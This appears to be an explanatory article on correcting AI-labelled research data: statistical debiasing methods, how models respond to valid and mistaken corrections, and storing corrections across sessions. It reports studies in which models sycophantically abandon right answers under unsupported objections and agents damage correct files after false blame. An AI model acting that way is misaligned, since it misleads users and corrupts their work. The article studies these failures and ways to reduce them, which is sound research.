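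Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For a share or an average, it comes down to one line:

**estimate = mean model label over all items + mean of (human label − model label) over the sample**

A label counts as 1 if the abstract reports a trial and 0 if it doesn't. The human label minus the model label is −1 for a false flag, +1 for a miss and 0 when the two agree. In the sample, this difference averages (20 − 25) / 500 = −0.01, or minus one percentage point. Adding that to the model's 30% gives 29%.

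The model's average equals the true average plus the model's average error. Because every abstract had the same chance of being sampled, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of that error. Subtracting this estimate from the model's average leaves the true average, give or take sampling noise. This works even if the model is poor, though the result is then less precise.

Any particular sample will differ a little from the expected one. If it happened to contain 30 false flags and 15 misses, the estimate would be 27%. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, allows for this. With *f* for the model's label, *Y* for the human's, *n* for the size of the sample and *N* for the number of items the model labelled, it is:

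**estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )**

The human and the model differ on 45 of the 500 abstracts, so the variance of the difference is 45/500 − 0.01², or about 0.09. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.09/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 2.8 percentage points. The second term under the square root is small and accounts for the 10,000 abstracts being only a sample of a larger literature.

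If the team used only the 500 human labels, the variance would be 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21, and the interval would be about 4.0 points either way. It would need about 1,000 human labels to reach 2.8 points. The model's labels halve the number of human labels needed here because the two match 91% of the time, so the differences between them vary much less than the labels do. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

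The saving disappears when the differences between the human and model labels vary more than the human labels themselves. Suppose only 5% of the abstracts report a trial and the model still gets 9% of its labels wrong. The human labels would have a variance of about 0.05 and the differences about 0.09, so the correction would add more noise than it removed. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. At λ = 1 the estimate is the one above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.74, which narrows the interval slightly, to about 2.6 points.

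### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know how a share varies, such as whether the share of abstracts that describe trials differs between countries. They usually answer this with a *regression*, which estimates how an outcome changes with other variables. Even a small share of wrong labels can make the results misleading. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

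Their solution, *design-based supervised learning*, starts with the team giving each document a known probability, π, of going to a human. The probabilities can differ between documents, but none can be zero. People label the documents that come up. The team then trains a small statistical model on those documents to predict the human label from the AI's label and anything else it knows about them. It trains this model in batches, so that no document's own human label helps to predict it. Finally, every document gets a corrected value:

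**corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)**

Here *g* is the small model's prediction, *Y* is the human label, and *R* is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 if not. The team runs its regression on these values as if they were ordinary labels.

Individual corrected values can look absurd. Suppose a human checks one document in 20, so π is 0.05, and one of the checked documents has a prediction of 0.8 but a human label of 0. Its corrected value is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. That document represents about 20 similar ones, and the other 19 keep their predicted 0.8, which adds up to 15.2, so the 20 values average exactly zero. The corrected values are therefore suitable for a regression, but a table shouldn't list them as values for individual documents.

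Prediction-powered inference, in the simple form above, uses the AI's labels directly. Design-based supervised learning first models how those labels relate to human ones, which helps when the AI makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. It also allows some outputs to have a higher chance of being checked than others, so a team can combine triage with an audit. In the example, the team could check all 3,000 flagged abstracts and a random 500 of the 7,000 unflagged ones. The 500 would contain about 29 misses, and counting each one 14 times would account for the roughly 400 misses among all the unflagged abstracts. After these 3,500 checks, about 3.7% of the labels would still be wrong, and the estimate would be 29%, within about 1.7 percentage points.

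Triage alone sets π to zero for every document outside the queue. Reweighting cannot fix this later, because there is no information about those documents to weight. A team that wants both a better table and an unbiased estimate should therefore draw its random sample at the start and record each document's selection probability with its label.

#### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested their method with 100 human labels on sets of about 500 texts. On a task about misinformation, the AI was right 77.6% of the time, and using its labels alone put the estimated share off by 9 percentage points. Their method removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a task about toxic language, where the AI was right only 56.6% of the time, the method barely improved on the human labels alone (4.9 points against 5.0).

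Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on regressions in four datasets. On average, both got closer to the right answer than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on one dataset of news articles it did worse than both the other method and human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. With fewer than 200 human labels, the methods became unstable. On the texts above, 100 labels were enough for Egami and colleagues, but they were estimating simple shares, which is easier than estimating several regression coefficients.

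Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On a hate speech dataset with 300 comments labelled by people, using the human labels alone gave a typical error of 5.2 percentage points. Prediction-powered correction without the λ weight raised the error to between 5.7 and 6.3 points, which shows the problem with the unweighted formula in real data. Design-based supervised learning gave an error of 4.8 to 4.9 points, lower than using the human labels alone.

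Wang and Li also found that corrections had smaller errors when they used the probabilities each model reported for all the categories instead of only the most likely category. This held for all nine combinations of model and dataset, with both methods. With design-based supervised learning, the improvement was equivalent to roughly 6% to 12% of the human labels on two of the three datasets and less on the third. Getting this improvement requires a system to store the probabilities rather than only the final label.

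### How often uncorrected labels mislead

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often researchers reach the wrong conclusion when they trust a model's labels without checking them. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o. One task was to judge whether a party manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with the human labels and once with each model's.

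A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. By this measure, the best models led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time and the smallest ones 50% of the time. These rates give equal weight to cases with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed one, GPT-4o's missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing.

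Good labels helped, but one task whose labels had an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Results close to the threshold of significance were the least reliable. Cheating would also be easy. In 94% of cases where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt made a difference look significant, and someone could choose to report only that combination.

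With 100 human labels and no model, tests found a significant difference in about 10% of cases where none existed. When the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, this false positive rate was 30% to 40%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also lowered the rate, but they missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

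This seems to contradict the tests in which corrected model labels beat human labels alone. This may be partly because those tests measured how far an estimate was from the right answer, while this study checked whether it fell on the correct side of a significance threshold. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still not reach significance. The study also treated a difference as absent whenever the full set of human labels didn't show it clearly, so some of its false positives may be real but weak effects.

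GPT-4o is an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with current ones. The closest work is *Benchmark Illusion*, which reran two published studies with different models as labellers. The first was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools. Human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on pupils' essays. Scores from eight models all gave positive and significant effects, but these were too small, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The second study found that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced that finding, while labels from others suggested that state television tends to blame officials for bad news.

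A more accurate model doesn't always give a better estimate either. In the same paper's simulation of a drug's side effects, where the true effect was 1.0, a labeller that was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was right 93.6% of the time but gave an estimate of 0.37. Its mistakes were mostly missed cases among treated patients, like those of the model in the first section's hypothetical trial.

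Wang and Li's results are more encouraging about current models. In their data on protests, uncorrected labels from all three models gave typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, lower than 450 human labels alone (5.2) and slightly lower than the corrected estimates (4.1 to 4.4). But on a dataset about opinion in news articles, the uncorrected probabilities from one model, Qwen3-32B, gave an error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for the human labels. A team needs some human labels for comparison to tell which of these situations it is in.

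### When the human labels are wrong too

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree. The reviewers of COVID-19 models, for example, disagreed on about a quarter of what they extracted. Chew and Williams (2026) tested the effects of such disagreement in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*.

The researchers simulated 50,000 documents, each with an AI score, and two human coders who labelled a random 10% of them. Some documents were harder than others, so the coders tended to make mistakes on the same ones. The true regression coefficient was 1. When the researchers treated the human labels as correct, the estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, depending on how noisy the labels were, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The correction worked as designed, but it moved the estimates toward the value implied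 by the coders' labels.

Combining the two coders' labels didn't help, because a vote can't remove a mistake that both of them make. The simple share of positive documents was affected much less, with an average bias below one percentage point. This was because the coders' false positives and false negatives largely cancelled out in this simulation, as the model's did in the example with the abstracts. A team shouldn't count on that happening in its own data.

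Chew and Williams's remedy is a second audit inside the first. An expert decides the correct label for a random sample of the items the coders labelled, again drawn with known probabilities. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the AI's. In every scenario, between 94% and 96% of the method's intervals contained the true value. Its typical error was also 10% to 17% lower than when using the expert's labels without the coders', except when the coders were so unreliable that their labels added almost nothing.

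The expert can spend most of the time on documents where the coders disagree, but also needs to check some where they agree. Many teams ask a senior colleague only to settle disputes, so the expert never sees documents on which both coders made the same mistake. EviSearch's queue similarly leaves out the cells that both agents got wrong. In the settings Chew and Williams simulated, it worked well to have people label 10% to 20% of the documents and an expert review 10% to 25% of those.

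They found the same pattern in about 116,000 real comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) had rated for personal attacks. The labels treated as correct in that test were estimates from a separate group of raters. The method also doesn't correct an expert's mistakes, so it can at best reproduce what the expert would have decided.

Some teams have no expert whose answer they would accept as final. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that uses several human labels per item, any of which may be wrong. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) requires no trusted human labels. Its method combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, which can all come from AI models, and uses the pattern of agreement among them to estimate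 how often each set is wrong.

This method requires an assumption that the others don't. Among texts with the same true label and measured features, such as length or difficulty, the labellers' mistakes must be unrelated to one another. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts to make this more plausible, and a team with more than three labellers can partly test it. Two agents that run on the same model and leave the same cells empty would be a poor choice, because their mistakes are likely to be related.

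## Getting the model to act on a correction

Suppose a reviewer sees that the system has swapped the two admission counts from a heart failure trial and types "these are the wrong way round". The model generates a new reply from everything in its context window, which now includes the paper, the instructions, its first answer and the reviewer's message. The new reply is not guaranteed to follow either the reviewer or the paper.

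When a user objects to an answer, the model may revise it correctly, keep a wrong answer, or drop a right one because the objection was mistaken. *Uptake* is whether the model changes its output as a valid correction requires. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model can seem very good at taking corrections because it accepts valid ones, but it also accepts mistaken ones.

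### Two rates

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the model's response to valid and unsupported objections separately. In simplified terms, their two rates are:

**fix rate = wrong answers corrected when the user supplies evidence / wrong answers challenged**

**drop rate = right answers abandoned under objection without evidence / right answers challenged**

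A good model has a high fix rate and a low drop rate. An objection can sound authoritative without evidence. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a plan for testing how AI systems judge scientific data, includes a message in which a student reports that a teaching assistant has found a problem in the student's data. This appeals to someone with some expertise, but doesn't identify the value that is supposedly wrong or explain why.

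Ma and colleagues tested four small open models on questions about facts, common misconceptions and algebra. They responded to the models' answers either with evidence, in the form of a reference note such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, or with an unsupported objection, suggesting a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" Given the note, the models fixed an average of 54% to 64% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. The share of right answers they dropped after the objection varied much more, from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both Llama models dropped right answers after the objection more often than they fixed wrong ones after seeing the note.

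Published sycophancy scores can hide this difference. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a widely used test, counts changes from wrong to right as sycophancy, as well as changes from right to wrong. SycEval also reports the two separately, and a team choosing a model should look at those figures instead of the total.

### When the user is right

Valid feedback usually helps a model correct its answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They removed complaints that reflected only personal preferences. Two models then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once with only a request to improve it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller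 Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

The larger model could fix most of the problems without being told what they were, while the smaller one failed to fix almost half even after a user had complained. These figures are rough because an AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and its agreement with a human annotator was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

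The judge was much more reliable (0.81) in a second test, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in code. The larger model fixed 96% of these errors with feedback and 86% without it, and the smaller one fixed 78% and 43%. In a smaller sample, the researchers varied how much the feedback revealed. The smaller model fixed 81% of the errors when the feedback explained the solution, 66% when it only described the problem, and 60% when it only said that something was wrong. Without feedback it fixed 49%. The larger model gained less from the extra detail, but the types of feedback ranked in the same order.

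Even very good feedback doesn't always work. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong attempt, another model with access to the right answer, and to a full solution where one existed, explained what had gone wrong but was not allowed to reveal the answer. Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the good feedback.

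The researchers had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task and the version of Claude, occurred because the model didn't follow clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others came from faulty feedback. Resistance to feedback didn't depend on how confident the model had been in its first answer, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making a model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried improved the results but didn't eliminate the errors.

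Claude 3.7 is an old model, and newer ones may resist less. The task was also harder than many research corrections, because the model had to work out the right answer itself. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how much difference stating the answer makes. When the user repeated the trivia questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, it still got 81 wrong. Further repetition fixed two of them by the fifth turn, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Stating the right answer fixed between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the wording.

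If a reviewer types in the correct admission counts, the model should therefore accept them fairly easily. But a comment such as "your analysis ignores patients who died before they could be readmitted" leaves the model to work out the fix. This is closer to the task in *Feedback Friction*, so the reviewer should be more prepared for a revision that seems to address the comment but doesn't solve the problem.

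### When the user is wrong

Tran also had the user reply "I think that's wrong" whether or not the model was right. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. After this objection, it dropped 71 of its right answers and fixed 12 of its 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. When the user instead stated a plausible wrong answer, without claiming that the model was mistaken, it dropped 77 right answers.

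Earlier models had the same problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 17%, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

Current models are better but still have this problem. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five of Google's Gemini models. On hard academic questions, mistaken criticism led the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to drop 70% of its right answers and the strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, to drop 7.5%. When reviewing code that already worked, the two models' rates were 28% and 9%.

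Giving in to a false correction can do more damage when the model is an agent that can change files. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 recent models 365 tasks in which someone wrongly faulted finished, correct work. In one, a teammate blamed the agent's earlier change for wrong financial totals. The agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence. The worst model, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often found the records that supported the work and then damaged it anyway.

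These tasks were deliberately harder than ordinary research, where an agent can usually open the paper or the data behind a disputed number. But the results are a good reason to have an agent make corrections in a copy of the analysis. Mao and colleagues also reduced the damage by 74% with software that intervened when it detected signs of an unjustified change.

### Why telling a model to stand firm can backfire

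Training a model not to give in to unsupported objections can also make it less likely to accept good evidence. Ma and colleagues showed each model pairs of replies to an unsupported objection and trained it to prefer the reply that kept the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task, the drop rate fell by 33 percentage points, but the fix rate also fell, by about 50 points.

The training reduced the drop rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and in nine of those 12 it also reduced the response to evidence. Training on both goals together helped, but didn't reliably remove the trade-off. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in giving way and in accepting evidence, which may be why it's hard to change one without the other. But on questions about obscure people and places, the same training cut Llama-3.1-8B's drop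 rate by 42 points and raised its fix rate by about 10, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. All four models were small, and large commercial models may behave differently.

Instructions can have the same effect as training. Bui found that prompts telling a model to be more stubborn reduced mistaken reversals only by making it reject valid hints as well.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that letting models reason before they commit to an answer works better, at least for small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before giving its final answer, it could write a reply up to a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

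When limited to 96 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, Qwen3-4B dropped 8.4% of its right answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% of its right answers but fixed 43.2% of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection contained no new information in either case. It prompted the model to work through the question again, which helped only when the model had enough tokens to finish.

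With long replies, objections significantly improved accuracy in all three tests of the Qwen models. In one test of another model, OLMo-2 7B, accuracy fell slightly, though again this could be chance. Many current models already reason before they reply, which may be part of why the strongest ones give way less. But some extraction systems ask for only a number. If the model can't reason first, such a system recreates Lee's short replies, and a reviewer's objections may do little good.

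Giving a model more room to reason is different from repeatedly asking it to reconsider. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that feedback loops and repeated reconsideration made models give in more than a single exchange did. A reviewer who gets the answer they wanted after a fourth objection shouldn't take it as confirmation that they were right.

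### When objections lower the error rate

Whether objections help overall depends on both the model and the user. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 values right. The user objects to half of its 100 errors, and the model fixes 80% of those 50, which removes 40 errors. The user also objects to a tenth of the 900 right values, and the model drops 40% of those 90, which adds 36 errors. The net gain in accuracy is 0.4 percentage points.

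After 140 objections, the table has only four fewer errors. In the accounting formula from the first section, *a* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. *w* therefore depends on both how often the user objects to right answers and how easily the model changes its answer.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Out of 1,000 values | Errors fixed | Right values lost | Net change in right values |
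|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| The model drops 20% of challenged right values instead of 40% | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| The user objects to 5% of right values instead of 10% | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| The model is half as likely to accept any objection | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| The model starts out 95% right instead of 90% | 20 | 38 | −18 |

A team can halve the number of mistaken objections without any retraining, and this helps exactly as much as halving the model's drop rate. Making the model less likely to change its answers in general prevents half of the losses but also half of the gains, so the table is slightly worse than in the original example.

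The same user makes the table worse when the model is better. This user helps only while the model's initial accuracy is below about 91%, according to the break-even formula in the first section, which Lee also derives for objections. A 90% accurate model is just below that threshold.

A drop rate of 40% is too pessimistic for the best current models. At 8%, which is close to what Bui measured for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the user in the original example would lose about seven right values instead of 36. A team can estimate its own rates by objecting to values it has already checked, both right and wrong.

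### How to give a correction

#### Cite the passage or data

The correction should include the evidence for it. For the swapped counts, a reviewer could write, "Table 2 on page 6 gives 31 admissions with telemonitoring and 44 without. You have them reversed." The evidence helps the model, and finding the page may also stop the reviewer from making a mistaken correction.

Tran tested this step by taking questions that four models had got wrong twice and giving the models one sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% when it didn't. In one of the tests, a sentence without the answer also turned up to 70% of right answers into wrong ones, so giving a model a loosely related citation may be worse than giving it none.

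It also helps to present evidence as a reference rather than as the user's opinion. Ma and colleagues gave models the same note, either as "a reference note" or as something the user thought. The second version lowered the average fix rate by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. So it's better to paste the passage than to paraphrase it as an opinion. These studies used text, so it is an inference that pointing to a row of data or a line of code works equally well.

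#### Ask the model to test the correction

A citation can be wrong or misread, so the model should open the source and check the correction against it before accepting it. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) tested a system that accepted a hint only if the model's own reasoning independently confirmed it. The system rejected all of the misleading hints, but it also rejected 12% of the valid ones. On harder mathematics problems, some pairs of models accepted misleading hints up to 4% of the time.

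The timing of the model's checking also matters. In Bui's method, the model lists its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the user's message. If the user objects specifically to a claim the model was confident about, the model checks the claim and changes it only if it finds an error. If the objection is vague, the model keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the model was unsure about a claim and the user identifies a specific fault, the model fixes the fault.

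On the academic questions, writing the list before reading the complaint led Flash-Lite to drop 15% of right answers instead of 70%. It made little difference for 4.0 Argon (7.5% against 6.2%), and in a small test on professional reports, Argon did slightly worse with the list than without it. Writing the same list after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit.

Adding "check this before you accept it" to a correction may therefore do less than expected, because the objection is already in the model's context. It would be better for the system to save the source page, the reason and a confidence level when it first extracts each value, so that the model could refer to that record whenever someone objects. This applies Bui's result to data extraction, which the study didn't test.

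The model should also say clearly whether it accepts the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models disagree with a user's false statement, they often do so indirectly, in two or three lines of a long reply. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 29% of the time when they read only indirect disagreement, and 47% of the time when the disagreement was explicit. The participants were looking for search terms, not correcting an AI, but a reviewer could easily miss an indirect objection in the same way. One plausible solution is to require every reply to begin with "accepted", "rejected" or "can't tell", followed by the evidence.

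#### Re-run the analysis

Once the model has accepted the right counts, it should rerun the code on the corrected table. Otherwise it might change the number in the text but leave the pooled estimate, the chart and the conclusion as they were. This recommendation is an inference, because none of these experiments tested rerunning a statistical analysis after a correction. The closest evidence is from Bui's coding agents, which could run tests to check whether a complaint was justified.

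#### Compare before and after

The strongest evidence for comparing versions comes from report writing. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise long reports. The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested changes. But when asked to add or correct one thing, they weakened or removed an average of 31% of the points the report had already covered. The figure was 21% when the request concerned only formatting. Citations often became less reliable too.

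Earlier corrections could also disappear. By the fourth version, one agent's report satisfied only 66% of the requests it had received, although every request was still in its context window. Giving OpenAI's agent a detailed editing plan reduced the share of points it damaged from 30% to 16%, and having a separate model make the edits reduced it to 11%. Neither solved the problem with citations. The agents also did less damage when they received several corrections at once, so collecting comments and sending them together may help. These were mostly older systems, and newer ones may preserve more.

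It's risky to leave the comparison to an AI judge that simply picks the better version. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real complaints that the larger model had resolved only when it saw the feedback. Their judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of these cases, and the researchers found signs that it favoured changes in style over changes in substance.

Ordinary software can list every cell that changed in a table. After the model fixes the swapped counts, the list should contain those two counts and the results calculated from them. If other trials' counts have changed, the model has done more than the reviewer asked. If the pooled risk ratio is exactly the same as before, the model has probably not re-run the analysis.

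## Making corrections last across queries

A month after fixing the swapped counts, the heart failure team opens a new session to add five more trials. The new session doesn't include the conversation where the team made the correction, and the model's weights haven't changed, so the system can make the same mistake again. *Persistence* is whether a correction still applies in later queries or sessions.

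By default, a correction often doesn't last beyond the session in which it was made. Zhou and Liu, in *Discussion of “LAMBDA”*, point out that LAMBDA, an agent for data analysis, starts every task from scratch and keeps no improvements from earlier sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also starts each session from scratch, but *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry corrections over. Users can write instruction files, and Claude can take its own notes on their corrections. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation. But Anthropic warns that Claude treats them as "context, not enforced configuration", so it can read a correction and still not follow it.

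Stored corrections can also save time. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* gives an example in which the agent spent more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users without its memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*, that memory includes corrections from earlier conversations. This was a single question, and the times don't show whether the answers were right.

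### Where to keep a correction

| What the team keeps or changes | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The saved conversation | Preserves the exact words and the case that prompted them | Someone has to reload it, and it may not fit in the context window |
| Memories that software retrieves | Work in new sessions without anyone reloading them | The search can miss a correction, or the model can ignore it |
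| Explicit rules | Tell the model what to do in new cases | Someone has to get the wording and scope right, and the model can still ignore them |
| Definitions and knowledge notes | Change how every later extraction treats a column | Old values stay wrong until the team extracts them again |
| A separate correction file | Puts the right value back after every run, whatever the model does | Doesn't help with cases that aren't in the file |
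| A classifier's stored examples | Takes effect at once, without training | Works only for classifiers that compare new cases with stored ones |
| The model's weights, by retraining | Changes behaviour without using any of the context window | Needs many examples and access to the weights, and makes a single correction hard to undo |

The best place to store a correction depends on its scope. The fix for the swapped counts belongs in a correction file, so that software can reapply it after every run. The decision to count only heart failure admissions belongs in a rule or in the column's definition, so that it also applies to trials the team hasn't found yet.

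For corrections that a person has typed, keeping the original conversation in an agent's context window may work nearly as well as supplying written rules, as long as the conversation still fits. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, found that an agent given only the conversation met 69% of the requirements in later tasks, compared with 90% when it was also given the lessons as written rules. But some of these tasks depended on lessons from the agent's own failed tool calls, which no user had mentioned, and the agent scored 0% on those with the conversation alone. The benchmark has ten such tasks. If all ten were among the 54 in this test, they would account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two scores.

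### From a remark to a rule

Suppose the system counts every hospital stay in one trial, and a reviewer writes, "No, we only want heart failure admissions here." Several steps have to happen before this remark can improve next month's extraction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a system that handles them automatically. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe another that they built for coding agents.

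The software first has to recognise a user's remark as a correction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model when these are inconclusive. It also groups repeated corrections of the same thing until the user accepts the result, because only the final version matters. TellOnce examines the message alone, then the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to. It must support any new rule with an exact quotation from the user, which makes it less likely to record a preference the user never expressed.

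The reviewer's comment won't make much sense next month, so the system has to reword it as an instruction. A good version would be "Count only admissions for heart failure. If the paper reports only admissions for any cause, leave the cell empty and flag it." The second sentence covers a case the reviewer didn't mention, so the reviewer should confirm it.

Rules may work better without a stated reason. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, every model they tested followed the rules equally well or slightly less well. They suggest that a model given a reason starts to evaluate the rule and sometimes overrides it. The advice to cite evidence when correcting an answer may still hold, because evidence helps a model judge whether a number is right, while a rule like this one records a choice the team has already made. The team can keep the reason in its own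 records without showing it to the model.

The word "here" could refer to this trial, this review or every review the team does. TellOnce would treat "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as a temporary instruction, but it would treat the same request about a whole project as a lasting rule for that project. If it can't determine the scope, it doesn't create a lasting rule. A reviewer can avoid this ambiguity by writing "for every trial in this review".

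The system then stores the rule with its scope, exceptions and *provenance* (where the correction came from, who made it and when). Without provenance, nobody can later check whether the rule reflects what the reviewer meant.

When someone starts on a new trial, the software has to find the rule again. Many systems use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and retrieve the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This works for the admissions rule, because the query will probably mention admissions, but not for a rule such as "put confidence intervals in brackets", which doesn't resemble any question about heart failure. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system therefore labels each rule as content or format, and supplies the format rules at the start of every session instead of searching for them.

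Rules also have to appear at the right time. The admissions rule is useless while the agent is looking for papers but essential when it opens a results table. Other rules, such as one for trials with less than six months of follow-up, can't be selected from the query alone because they depend on something the agent has yet to read. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system searches its rules again between tool calls, using everything the agent has read so far. To decide when a rule should appear, it goes back to the original session and asks a model at what point knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake.

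Finally, the team may later decide to count all cardiovascular admissions. The new rule should then replace the old one. TellOnce compares every correction with its existing rules and can revise or replace them. It changes the stored rule if the user says "from now on", but not if the user says "this time". Neither system can determine whether a rule was right.

### How much each step added in Decision Context

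To measure whether corrections last, Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a benchmark of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 works on a task about one company, Acme, and receives corrections. In a new session, it then gets a similar task about another company, Beta, so repeating a stored fact about Acme is not enough. The agent's tools return fixed results so that every memory system gets the same evidence.

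GPT-4 scored each answer against three to eight requirements, and *compliance* is the weighted share that the agent met. If the agent broke a requirement that ordinary software could check, such as a limit on the number of tool calls, it scored zero. Average compliance was 10% without stored corrections, 12% with Mem0 and 15% with Zep. Mem0 and Zep are existing systems that mainly store facts, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor note that both might do better with different settings.

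They then compared five versions of their own approach, most of which built on the one before.

| Version | What it does | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Cuts old sessions into pieces and pastes in the ones that resemble the new query | 55% |
| Labelled pieces | Marks which messages were corrections and drops conversational filler | 63% |
| Linked records | Connects each decision to the people, subjects and evidence involved, and searches again after tool calls | 70% |
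| Rules from failed tool calls | Has a model read the log of tool calls and write rules about recurring failures | 82% |
| Rules from corrections too | Turns human corrections into rules as well, and delivers each one when the agent needs it | 95% |

Linking the records helped most when a correction was hard to find, for example because it came early in a long conversation. Compliance in those scenarios rose from 37% to 82%. In one scenario with 100 stored corrections, plain retrieval scored 0%, linked records 80% and the final version 100%.

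In the fourth version, the agent reliably followed the rules that a model had written from the tool log but, unexpectedly, often ignored the human corrections, which still arrived as excerpts from old conversations. Vahdat and Vaezipoor then rewrote the human corrections as rules too. The final version added an average of 159 tokens to each query, compared with about 1,700 for plain retrieval.

Storing corrections can also do harm. In one scenario, the agent had to avoid applying a correction to a case where it didn't belong. It scored 100% with no memory, 40% with plain retrieval, 0% with each of the next three versions, and 100% again with the final version. Tests of stored corrections should therefore include tasks that the system already gets right without them.

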